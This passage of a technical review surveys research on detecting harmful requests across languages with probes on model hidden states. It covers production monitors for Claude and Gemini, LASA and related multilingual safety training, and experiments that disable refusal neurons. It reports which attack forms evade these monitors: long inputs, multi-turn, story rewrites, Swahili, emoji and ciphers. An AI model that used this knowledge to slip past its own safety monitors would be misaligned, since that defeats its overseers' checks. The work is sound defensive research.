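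To check the choice of layer 57, Verma and colleagues also trained the detector at three other layers and tested each version on the four sets that include harmless text. Accuracy averaged 73.4% at layer 57, compared with 64.4% at layer 10, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer. This is the best evidence for their method, because a detector can't score well on these sets by flagging everything. But the nearest alternative was 18 layers away, so the comparison shows only that the U-Score picked a better layer than these three, not that it picked the best one.

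### Probes that learn how harmful requests are worded

Even a layer that represents translations alike might not make a detector sensitive to harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that harm probes mostly learn trigger words and the sentence patterns that harmful requests tend to follow. They trained probes on seven open models, using harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either of two other collections. They then tested the probes on collections that they had not used in training. These are their results for two of the models:

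| Model and harmful training set | New prompts from the training collections classified correctly | Unfamiliar harmless prompts passed (Dolly) | Unfamiliar harmful prompts caught (HarmBench) | Unfamiliar harmful prompts caught (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
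| Llama-3.1 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The larger model did no better. The collapse probably happened because Alpaca consists of instructions, while the two harmful training sets consist largely of questions. A probe could separate them perfectly by telling questions from instructions, and would then classify harmful instructions as harmless. The table also gives results at only one fixed threshold, so the probes may still have ranked many harmful prompts above harmless ones, with both below the threshold.

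For comparison, Wang, Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short sequences of words. On new prompts from the training collections, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. A high score on such a test is therefore no evidence that a probe detects meaning, since a classifier that only counts words can get nearly the same score. The probes may still use different clues from the classifier.

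In a more direct experiment, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes passed only 8–37% of these harmless prompts and flagged the rest. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless prompts to break the pattern, and the probes passed 83–100% of them. The content was harmless both times, so the sentence pattern must have caused most of the false alarms. Alarming words had a similar effect. The probes flagged 40–80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain such words.

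Probes missed most unfamiliar AdvBench prompts at every layer tested. Across three models, they caught 23–33% at the first layer, 32–46% at a middle layer and 34–43% at the last. These tests were all in English, but they matter for detectors that read language-neutral layers. If the middle layers represent "this is an instruction" the same way in English and Swahili, a probe that has learned that pattern will transfer very well to Swahili without detecting harm in either language.

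Wang, Wei and colleagues also asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm and that probes fail to use this understanding. But they tested the models' answers only on the original test collections, not on the harmless imitations, and a classifier that uses only word counts can do well on collections like these.

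The probes' training data also contained no harmless prompts that imitated harmful ones, so a probe that relied on wording made almost no mistakes in training. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training produces unreliable detectors, but they don't show whether the hidden states contain a more reliable signal of harm.

### Pairs of requests on the same topic

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with 450 pairs of requests, each containing a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic in a similar form. For instance, requests to deploy a malicious program and to analyse one during an authorised security investigation share much of their vocabulary. Schwarz trained probes for five open models on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on the pairs. The table gives AUROC, with results on the main set of 70 pairs in the last column.

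| Detector and training data | Ordinary test prompts | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, ordinary prompts | 99.6–99.9% | 70.1–86.0% |
| Text classifiers, ordinary prompts | 97.6–98.7% | 53.5–56.7% |
| Improved probes, 3,008 requests in 43 categories | Not comparable | 94.5–97.4% |
| Probes, matched pairs | Not applicable | 98.0–99.5% |
| Text classifiers, matched pairs | Not applicable | 95.4–95.5% |

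The text classifiers used only short sequences of words or letters, and they fell almost to chance on the pairs. The probes fell much less, so they had picked up something beyond vocabulary. They were still unusable as filters, because at the thresholds Schwarz had set on ordinary prompts, they flagged 69–99% of the legitimate requests as well as 94–100% of the harmful ones.

Better training data largely solved the ranking problem. The improved probes were trained on a wider range of harmful and harmless subjects, though not on matched pairs, and their method gave less weight to directions in which all requests vary. The hidden states therefore contain much of the distinction that the first probes missed. With thresholds set in advance, though, the improved probes still flagged 13–26% of the legitimate requests.

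The results after training on matched pairs are less impressive than they look, because text classifiers trained the same way reached 95%. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, so the harmful and legitimate versions may differ in style in ways a classifier can learn. Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand, but a person checking that two requests concern the same topic could easily miss differences in style.

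### A fair test of whether a detector reads meaning

Changing the meaning and the wording of a request separately gives opposite predictions for the two kinds of detector:

| Change to a harmful request | A detector that reads meaning | A detector that reads wording |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the harmful content, keep the wording pattern | Stops flagging it | Keeps flagging it |
| Keep the harmful content, change the wording, language or script | Keeps flagging it | Often stops flagging it |

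A fair test of a harm detector varies both how requests are written and whether they are harmful, using a single threshold chosen beforehand. A detector could pass by flagging everything if all the requests were harmful, or by flagging nothing if all were harmless. OMNIGuard's results on harmful prompts therefore don't show how often it wrongly flags harmless ones. For every new language or cipher, the test needs harmless requests in the same form, worded like the harmful ones. Testers should also check that the model can read that form, since failure on unreadable text doesn't show how a detector handles meaning.

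Simple classifiers can show whether a test set contains shortcuts. Balani and Panda's classifier, which used only prompt length, reached an AUROC of 68.8% when harmful and harmless prompts came from unrelated collections, and 53.4% when both came from XSTest. A classifier based on counts of individual words should also score close to chance before anyone concludes that a probe detects meaning.

Testers also need to keep whole datasets out of training, not just some prompts from each, because a harm detector can learn shortcuts specific to a dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier identified a prompt's dataset from a model's hidden states 86–89% of the time. Of the 50 features a harm detector relied on most, 14 were shortcuts that failed when the researchers held out a dataset.

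When tests meet more of these conditions, probes keep a smaller advantage over word counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 88–93% for probes on XSTest, compared with 73% for the best text classifier. On OR-Bench, which different people wrote by a different method, the probes trained on XSTest scored 67–84% and the text classifier scored 64%. The probes also flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

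Of the experiments on language, Balani and Panda's comes closest to a fair test because it changes the language while controlling the wording. Their English-trained probes did well in French but fell almost to chance in Amharic. In English, the best layer depended on which harmless prompts were used. Replacing ordinary harmless prompts with ones that sounded similar to the harmful prompts moved the best layer from 13 to 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 3 to 20 of 32 in Aya Expanse 8B.

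Balani and Panda suggest that a network needs more computation to distinguish meaning than to detect surface clues. If so, a developer who picks a layer using easy examples may pick one that is too early. But Balani and Panda chose each layer for its performance in English, and in many models the representations of different languages separate again towards the output. Some of the detector's collapse in Amharic could come from reading Qwen at 82% of its depth, and a layer chosen both to distinguish meaning and to work across languages might do better.

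### The detectors around Claude and Gemini

Outsiders can't attach a probe to a closed model, but its developer can. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic uses one to look for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Instead of choosing a layer, the probe joins the hidden states from all $L$ layers into one long list for each token $t$:

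$$p_t = \sigma\big(W\,[h_t^{(1)};\, h_t^{(2)};\, \ldots;\, h_t^{(L)}] + b\big)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. This is the SWiM design that He and colleagues compared with their own probe. Cunningham and colleagues tested SWiM on about 7,000 attempts to get weapons information from Claude. The training data contained no attempts by the same people. When the probe read every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

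The probe almost matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and used a tiny fraction of the compute, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two detectors made different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked much better than either alone. In the full system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe therefore monitors every conversation and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the total, to the text classifier. The final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial, the system ran in the background on real traffic and flagged 0.05% of requests.

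Both detectors read the answer as well as the request. An earlier Anthropic system judged the two separately, and attackers got past it by scattering a harmful request through harmless-looking text. Cunningham and colleagues found that such requests often became detectable once the model began combining the pieces in its answer. This matches the late harm signal that Chua and colleagues found for program code.

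Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four in the same number of attempts, so luck could explain part of the improvement. The results combine many kinds of attack and don't show how the system handles requests written in a particular language or cipher.

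Google's probes read much less of the network. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) attached probes to a single layer halfway up the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on several unfamiliar kinds of input. The table compares a basic probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with the design they selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge.

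| Type of input | Basic probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks in known disguises missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

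The basic probe fails on long inputs because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilute a short harmful passage. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. All the probes read the same layer, so how a detector combines tokens can matter a lot even when the layer stays the same.

The selected probe still missed over 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, about twice as many as Gemini missed when asked to judge them. The rewriting changes the wording, but Gemini reads the language well, so poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the misses. The probe did better than Gemini on harmless questions that resemble attacks, perhaps because Kramár and colleagues trained it on such questions.

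A combined system let the probe decide clear cases and sent uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. The new designs did little to stop attackers who use adversarial optimisation to search for inputs that a detector misses.

Kramár and colleagues did not test a probe that reads every layer, so the two companies' results can't show which approach is better. *ForeSight* (2026) reports that, within one model, Llama-3.1 8B, combining selected signals from many layers gave an F1 score of 73.1, compared with 59.9 for the best single layer. F1 is higher when a detector catches more harmful items and raises fewer false alarms. On some tests, the choice of a single layer can matter very little. *D²-Monitor* (2026) reports F1 scores between 89.1 and 89.7 at four layers of a model that fills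 in masked words.

A probe that reads every layer can use surface clues from the early layers as well as meaning from the later ones, so its better scores don't show that it detects meaning better. This hardly matters if a developer only wants to catch attacks, and there is little reason to restrict the detector to the layer where the model represents the same request similarly across languages. The choice of layer matters more when a developer uses the detector's score to train the model, because the training then has to change particular layers.

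## Training safety at the layer where languages converge

If a model's middle layers represent a Swahili request much as they represent its English original, safety training that relies on those layers should carry over from English to Swahili. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this idea so far. It limits safety training to English, Chinese and Korean, then tests the models in ten languages.

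In the Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment (LASA) method, a developer first finds the layer where a model groups requests most strongly by meaning, then trains a small harm classifier on that layer, and finally trains the model to answer according to the classifier's output.

### Finding the semantic bottleneck

Yang and colleagues ran the same requests through a model in several languages and grouped the hidden states at each layer once by request, with translations together, and once by language. They used the silhouette score to measure how well each grouping fitted the hidden states.

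For a hidden state $x$, let $a(x)$ be its average distance to the other members of its group, and $b(x)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

$$s(x) = \frac{b(x) - a(x)}{\max(a(x),\, b(x))}$$

The score for a grouping, $S$, is the average of $s(x)$ over all the hidden states. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and falls below 0 when hidden states tend to lie closer to another group than to their own. The semantic bottleneck is the layer where grouping by meaning beats grouping by language by the widest margin:

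$$L^{*} = \arg\max_{l}\left(S_l^{\text{meaning}} - S_l^{\text{language}}\right)$$

In an invented example, two requests are each written in both English and Swahili, and their four hidden states form the corners of a rectangle. One side is the distance between the two requests, and the other is the distance between the two languages.

| Layer | Distance between requests | Distance between languages | Score by meaning | Score by language | Difference |
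|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 12 | −0.25 | 0.60 | −0.85 |
| Middle | 12 | 5 | 0.60 | −0.25 | 0.85 |
| Late | 3 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

In the middle layer, each hidden state is 5 away from its translation. It is 12 away from the other request in the same language and 13 away from the other request in the other language, an average of 12.5. The score for grouping by meaning is (12.5 − 5)/12.5 = 0.6. When the states are grouped by language, each is 12 away from the only other member of its group and an average of 9 away from the other group (5 and 13), so the score is (9 − 12)/12 = −0.25. The difference between the two scores is largest in the middle layer, so that layer is the bottleneck.

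Real models followed the same pattern, with language dominating near the input and output and meaning dominating in between. Yang and colleagues located the bottleneck in seven models:

| Model | Number of layers | Bottleneck layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 14 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 19 | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 29 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 29 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 21 | 58.3% |
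| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 42 | 65.6% |

They conclude that the bottleneck's position scales with the number of layers, but this holds only loosely. The bottleneck is at layer 29 in two Qwen2.5 models, although one has 16 more layers than the other. Relative to the total number of layers, it is deepest in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but in the largest Qwen3 model. A developer would therefore have to locate it in each new model. The choice of translation tool mattered little, since GPT-4o, Google Translate and an open translation model all led to a clear bottleneck in Llama.

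The bottleneck's general location is more certain than its exact layer. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) applied four measures of how much languages share, not including the silhouette score, to 21 models, and the measures disagreed. In some models, including Qwen3 8B, two directions accounted for 98% of the variation between hidden states at the layer where sharing peaked, while much of the information about language lay in the remaining directions. A score based on ordinary distances depends mostly on the directions that vary most, so it could miss small but consistent differences between languages. Sharing still peaked in the middle layers of several model families.

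The calculation also doesn't involve harm, so the layer that best groups translations might not be the best one for detecting harm across languages. Yang and colleagues plotted Llama's representations of harmful and harmless requests in English and Swahili. Near the input and output, each language formed its own cluster, with its own boundary between harmful and harmless requests, so a classifier trained on English near the output could learn a boundary that is wrong for Swahili. In the middle layers, the harmful requests in both languages formed one cluster and the harmless ones another. Two-dimensional plots like these can distort distances, so they only suggest that the middle layers are better.

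### From a classifier to a refusal

In the second step, Yang and colleagues freeze the model and train the classifier on hidden states from the bottleneck. The classifier is a small neural network with roughly 0.2% as many parameters as the model, and it produces one number, $z$, for each request. With $s = 1$ for a harmful request and $s = 0$ for a harmless one, training minimises

$$L_{\text{classifier}} = -\,s\log\sigma(z) - (1-s)\log\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

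where $\sigma$ turns $z$ into a probability that the request is harmful. The loss is small when the classifier gives a high probability to the correct label.

In the third step, they train the model on examples of good and bad answers. They mainly use KTO, a method that learns from individual answers labelled desirable or undesirable. KTO compares the probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ with its probability under a fixed reference model:

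$$r = \log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x, z)}{P_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x, z)}$$

Training raises $r$ for desirable answers and lowers it for undesirable ones. In ordinary KTO the probabilities depend only on the request, but in LASA they also depend on the classifier's output.

The model receives that output as text. When the classifier flags a request, LASA inserts a short English passage before the answer, to the effect that the request is harmful and the model should refuse it in the user's language. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

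LASA's third step can change weights throughout the model, so safety training isn't confined to the bottleneck. Only the classifier depends on one particular layer. HARC tries to repair the path from the middle layers to refusal, whereas LASA bypasses that path by writing out the verdict, which lets every layer use it, including those below the bottleneck. A model that fails to refuse a Swahili request on its own may well follow an English instruction to refuse it.

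### Results in ten languages

Yang and colleagues took harmful training requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and had GPT-4o write the refusals. They tested the trained models on MultiJail and on translations of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. For comparison, they trained the same models with six ordinary methods: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and five methods that learn from better and worse answers, including KTO, ORPO, CPO and MPO. The table compares LASA with whichever ordinary method did best in each row.

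| Attack success rate | Before training | Best ordinary method | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, all languages, both test sets | 24.7% | 4.4% (KTO) | 2.8% |
| Llama, Swahili, MultiJail | 46% | 19% (KTO) | 8% |
| Llama, Swahili, HarmBench | 58% | 23% (ORPO) | 16% |
| Llama, Bengali, MultiJail | 39% | 9% (KTO) | 5% |
| Llama, Bengali, HarmBench | 65% | 15% (KTO, ORPO) | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all languages, both test sets | 18.8% | 7.0% (ORPO) | 4.1% |
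| Qwen, Swahili, MultiJail | 56% | 44% (CPO) | 13% |
| Qwen, Swahili, HarmBench | 86% | 56% (ORPO) | 25% |
| Qwen, Bengali, MultiJail | 27% | 11% (KTO) | 5% |
| Qwen, Bengali, HarmBench | 52% | 14% (ORPO) | 16% |

Ordinary KTO with the same three training languages already lowers Llama's rate from 24.7% to 4.4%, so the full drop to 2.8% overstates LASA's effect. LASA's clear advantage is in Swahili. On MultiJail, Qwen's Swahili rate was between 44% and 57% with the six ordinary methods and 13% with LASA.

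The evidence for LASA depends heavily on Swahili, which accounts for most of its advantage. In the other nine languages, Llama averaged 1.8% with LASA and 2.4% with KTO. Qwen averaged 2.4% with LASA and 2.1% with ORPO, so LASA's whole advantage over the best ordinary method on Qwen came from Swahili. This is partly because ordinary training carried over well to most of the other languages, leaving little to improve.

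The published rates are nearly all whole percentages, so the researchers probably used about 100 requests per language from each test set. With that few requests, chance could easily explain a two-point difference in Bengali, but the difference in Swahili on Qwen is far too large to be chance. When Yang and colleagues retrained Llama on data from each of the other two translation tools, its Swahili rates on MultiJail were 5% and 9%, close to the original 8%.

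The measured Swahili rate is less certain. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people checked 200 of its verdicts across the ten languages. At least 95% of the checked verdicts were right in each of the other nine languages, but only 80% were right in Swahili. If the check covered the languages equally, 16 of 20 Swahili verdicts were right.

GPT-4o also had only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", so it could count a garbled answer as safe. Some of the Swahili answers that Yang and colleagues present as successes make little sense. In one, Qwen apologises for not knowing what to ask for. In another, Llama says that it can reveal detailed information and will then advise the opposite. The paper also shows a Swahili refusal to an Italian request. This may be an error in preparing the examples, or the model may have answered in the wrong language.

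Rates from different research groups are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues measured 39% for untrained Llama-3.1 8B on the Bengali part of MultiJail. Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), who train selected neurons instead of attaching a classifier to one layer, reported 65.7% for the same model in *Safety Kernel*.

LASA did little harm to general ability. Llama scored 65.0% on English MMLU before and after training, and its score on translated versions rose from 48.5% to 50.0%. If the classifier had flagged most harmless text outside English, the translated scores should have dropped. But exam questions don't resemble harmful requests, and Yang and colleagues give no refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous. They also left out requests that could be harmful or harmless depending on the answer, where a yes-or-no classifier is most likely to cause problems.

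### What the classifier adds

Yang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and ORPO in the third step. They ran all three training methods with and without the classifier, so the results show how much difference the classifier makes. The table shows results averaged across MultiJail and HarmBench.

| Model and training method | All languages, without classifier | All languages, with classifier | Swahili, without classifier | Swahili, with classifier |
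|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% | 4.0% | 41.5% | 19.0% |
| Llama, KTO | 4.4% | 2.8% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama, ORPO | 4.7% | 2.9% | 25.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 3.2% | 59.0% | 15.5% |
| Qwen, KTO | 10.7% | 4.1% | 65.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 7.0% | 3.7% | 50.5% | 28.5% |

The classifier helped in all six cases, so the improvement doesn't depend on KTO. It might not depend on the bottleneck either. Unlike the ordinary methods, LASA gives the model a component trained only to recognise harmful requests and an explicit instruction to refuse them. Perhaps any reasonably good classifier would have the same effect, whichever layer it read.

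To test this, Yang and colleagues trained the classifier at four other layers of Llama, two near the input and two near the output, and repeated the rest of the procedure. The attack success rate rose as the classifier moved away from the bottleneck in either direction. It was 8.0% with the classifier on the last layer, worse than the 4.4% that KTO achieved without a classifier.

This is the best evidence that the layer matters, because all the versions had a classifier and an instruction to refuse. It also shows that a poorly placed classifier can make a model less safe. One likely reason is that the model comes to rely on the inserted instruction. If most refusals in training come with that instruction, the model learns to answer when the instruction is absent, including when the classifier misses a harmful request.

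The bottleneck, layer 14, outperformed layers near the two ends of the network, but Yang and colleagues did not test the layers close to it, so layer 10 or layer 18 might work as well. They also ran the test on only one model.

Two further controls would help. The first would use a separate moderation model that reads the request as text, such as PolyGuard, to trigger the same instruction. If that worked equally well, LASA's success would come from having a good classifier and would be little evidence about the middle layers. The second would skip the third step and block every request that the classifier flags, to test whether training the model adds anything.

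### What other studies found at these layers

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, examined Gemma 2 9B and the two models that Yang and colleagues studied most closely, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They broke hidden states down into features and looked for those that predict whether the model's answer will be harmful. Languages shared these features most in the middle third of the network in Llama and Gemma, and in the last third in Qwen. Qwen's last third starts at about layer 19, its bottleneck in the LASA experiments. The two studies therefore roughly agree on where languages converge, though they used different measures and partly different languages.

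However, the features predicted harmful answers best in later layers. In Llama, those associated with harmful answers peaked at layer 26 or above in seven of the eight languages. This doesn't contradict LASA, because Upadhyaya and Sikdar predicted the model's answer from hidden states at the end of the prompt, so their features probably reflect the model's decision more than the harmfulness of the request. Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference between the last token of the request and the last marker before the answer.

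One of their interventions also shows that a layer where languages converge can still carry language-specific information. At layer 19, they removed Vietnamese features linked to harmless answers and replaced those linked to harmful answers with the corresponding Chinese ones. Llama kept writing in Vietnamese, but the share of Vietnamese lines in Qwen's output fell by 61 percentage points. LASA avoids this side effect because it only reads the bottleneck, but a method that steers the model or changes weights there might not. The most language-neutral layer may also be slightly too late in the network for steering, as it was in Sarvam-30B.

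Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, looked for the layers that most influence refusal. They scaled the weights of each layer of Llama-3.1 8B up and down and measured the change in the number of safe answers to 36,000 requests in 18 languages. Layer 8 had a strong effect in many languages. Other layers mattered mainly in particular languages, such as layers 12 to 14 in Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 in Dutch. The layer that most affects refusal across languages is well below the bottleneck at layer 14, so the silhouette score is a poor guide to which weights a developer should change.

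It may still be a good guide to where a classifier should read. Li, Song and colleagues examined features that harmful requests activate in the same model. Those at layer 3 mostly reflected individual words, and those at layer 7 concrete dangers such as making weapons. Features for intent and deception appeared at layer 11, and features for broader kinds of wrongdoing at layer 15. If these few examples are typical, a classifier at layer 14 reads the request after the network has begun to represent the user's intent.

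The researchers argue that one layer isn't enough. They built a filter that removes fine-tuning examples likely to weaken a model's refusals, using one layer that matters across languages and others chosen for each language. They compared it with *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, which does the same with a single layer. After fine-tuning on the filtered data, three of four models gave fewer harmful answers with the multi-layer filter than with the single-layer one. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B, whose harmful answers were 31.8% as common as with random filtering when the multi-layer filter was used, and 31.5% as common with the single-layer filter. A version of LASA that reads several layers might therefore help some models more than others.

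### Languages the model reads poorly

The classifier can only detect harm that the model has understood. Yang and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy in Swahili with the model's Swahili score on MMLU, across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Accuracy rose with the MMLU score and then levelled off, which they describe with the curve

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{harm}} = c\left(1 - a\,e^{-b\,\cdot\,\text{accuracy}_{\text{MMLU}}}\right)$$

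where $c$ is the level that accuracy approaches, and $a$ and $b$ set how far below it accuracy starts and how quickly it rises. The curve accounts for 98.8% of the variation. That is less impressive than it sounds, because they list only six sizes of Qwen2.5 and the formula has three adjustable constants. But Thai and the Qwen3 models gave a similar pattern, and it fits Verma and colleagues' finding that OMNIGuard generally worked better in languages that the underlying model handled better.

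If the pattern holds, a model that learns more Swahili also becomes easier to make safe in Swahili, without any Swahili safety data. LASA would then do little for languages that a model has barely learned. The LASA tests included no language with less text available than Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. Oppong and colleagues found that harm probes trained on English often gave harmful requests in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe. A classifier trained on English, Chinese and Korean would probably miss many of those requests too.

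Accuracy in Swahili may depend on easy examples. Balani and Panda's English-trained probes on Qwen2.5 7B did much worse in Swahili when the harmless prompts were worded like harmful ones. LASA's classifier reads the same model, and if it has the same weakness, LASA would either miss harmful Swahili requests or refuse many harmless ones.

### Emoji, ciphers and program code

Yang and colleagues also tested requests written partly in emoji. In some requests, the emoji stood fairly directly for the words they replaced, while in others the model had to infer the harmful meaning from a loose or metaphorical sequence.

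| Attack success rate | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | ORPO | MPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning fairly direct | 29% | 4% | 7% | 3% | 10% | 3% |
| Meaning has to be inferred | 33% | 10% | 15% | 4% | 21% | 11% |

LASA did as well as any other method when the meaning was direct. When the model had to infer the meaning, LASA's rate rose to 11%, compared with 4% for ORPO. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the several steps of reasoning these requests require. Those steps may finish only in layers above the bottleneck, so the classifier would run before the network had finished computing the request's meaning. This can't be the whole explanation, because KTO and MPO use no classifier and did worse than LASA.

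Some of the 11% may also be harmless. The only failure shown in the paper is labelled "unsafe", but the paper describes the answer as safe and off-topic, and says the model treated the request as an exercise in risk analysis.

LASA's tests didn't include ciphers or program code, and earlier results suggest that it would do much better on ciphers than on code. Once Llama-3.1 8B had learned a cipher, probes by He and colleagues detected harm in requests written in it almost perfectly. Those probes read every layer, but a classifier at the bottleneck could plausibly work too. Chua and colleagues found almost no harm signal at any layer of the same model when requests were written as code. LASA's classifier would then have little to detect, unless training it on examples in code revealed a signal that Chua and colleagues' directions missed.

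### Extending refusal without choosing a layer

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, also extended refusal to languages left out of safety training, but without using a classifier or choosing a layer. They cite LASA but don't include it in their main comparison.

The method uses two copies of the same model. One stays fixed and receives a request in both English and a second language, such as Bengali, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The other receives only the Bengali request and is trained to match the fixed copy's token probabilities. It thus learns to respond to the Bengali request as it would if it also had the English version.

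Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. On MultiJail, the failure rate of Llama-3 8B in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, while other training methods left it between 15% and 77%. The model's average failure rate across ten languages fell from 21.2% to 2.0%, with no loss on a multilingual version of MMLU. Without the English version of the request, the average fell only to 8.0%.

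These results suggest that safety training doesn't need to be tied to the bottleneck. The method may still work through the shared middle layers, but a developer doesn't have to find them to use it.

Qin and colleagues also raise a doubt about LASA's best result. They count invalid answers, meaning unintelligible or irrelevant ones, as failures along with harmful ones. After one version of their training, Qwen3 8B still failed on 63.8% of Swahili requests, down from 94.9%. Only 6.7% of its answers were harmful, while 57.1% were invalid. They found this problem only in Qwen models in Swahili, which is also where LASA has its largest advantage.

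A judge that can choose only between "safe" and "unsafe" might have marked many of those invalid answers as safe. The same judge scored the ordinary methods in the LASA experiments, and they still failed on 44% to 57% of MultiJail's Swahili requests, so lenient judging probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A separate count of invalid answers would show how many of LASA's Swahili refusals a Swahili speaker would recognise as refusals.

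## Training the neurons that languages share

LASA attaches its classifier to a single layer, but the neurons that help a model refuse may be spread over many. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for these neurons in English and nine other languages. They linked the neurons into chains that run from layer to layer, found which chains English shares with each of the other languages, and used the results to choose less than 1% of the model's parameters to train. Their work extends *Who Transfers Safety?*, in which Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) selected individual neurons without linking them.

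### Finding the chains

Miao and colleagues studied neurons in the feed-forward networks. For each language, they took 802 harmful requests paired with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests paired with normal answers. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the refusals, and listed the top 3% in every layer. They made a second list for the ordinary answers and removed its neurons from the first list, because many neurons contribute to any fluent text. They call the remaining ones safety neurons.

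They then used two tests to find links between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. The co-activation test finds pairs that tend to be active on the same harmful requests, and less so on harmless ones. The intervention test replaces one neuron's activity with its average on harmless requests, then measures how much the safety neurons in the next layer change. A link counts if the change is clearly larger than random neurons would cause. A pair of neurons goes into a chain if it passes either test.

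Two neurons can be active together because both respond to something earlier in the network, so only the intervention test shows that one affects the other. In Gemma 2 9B, co-activation selected 3,923 neurons and intervention only 108. In Qwen3 8B, the numbers were 4,773 and 1,812. Most of Gemma's chains therefore show only correlation, and a signal may not travel along them.

### Disabling the chains

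To check that the chains support refusal, Miao and colleagues set each neuron in the chains to its average activity on harmless requests. They then measured attack success rates in languages other than English on MultiJail and on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful instructions.

| Model and test set | Unchanged | All of a language's chains disabled | Only the chains shared with English disabled | Random set as large as the shared one disabled |
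|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5% | 82.7% | 91.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 77.4% | 79.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4% | 60.3% | 52.7% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 61.2% | 53.7% | 41.1% |

The random sets had almost no effect, so the damage doesn't come just from disabling that many neurons. In a stricter control on Qwen, Miao and colleagues disabled safety neurons that scored as equally important but belonged to no chain. This raised the attack success rate on AdvBench-x by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 61.1 for neurons in the chains. Looking for links therefore identifies something the importance scores don't capture.

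In Qwen, disabling all the chains did less damage than disabling only the shared ones, which is surprising because the full set includes the shared chains. Some of the neurons outside the shared chains may work against refusal, as attention in the last layer of Sarvam-30B does. Alternatively, disabling more neurons may make the model less fluent, and the judge may count garbled answers as harmless. Miao and colleagues don't report how fluent the answers were, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

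Either way, the effects of different neurons don't add up, and the 91.7% doesn't mean that nearly all refusal depends on the shared chains. The difference on MultiJail was also under two points, and the order was reversed in Llama, where disabling the shared chains did 57–74% as much damage as disabling all the chains.

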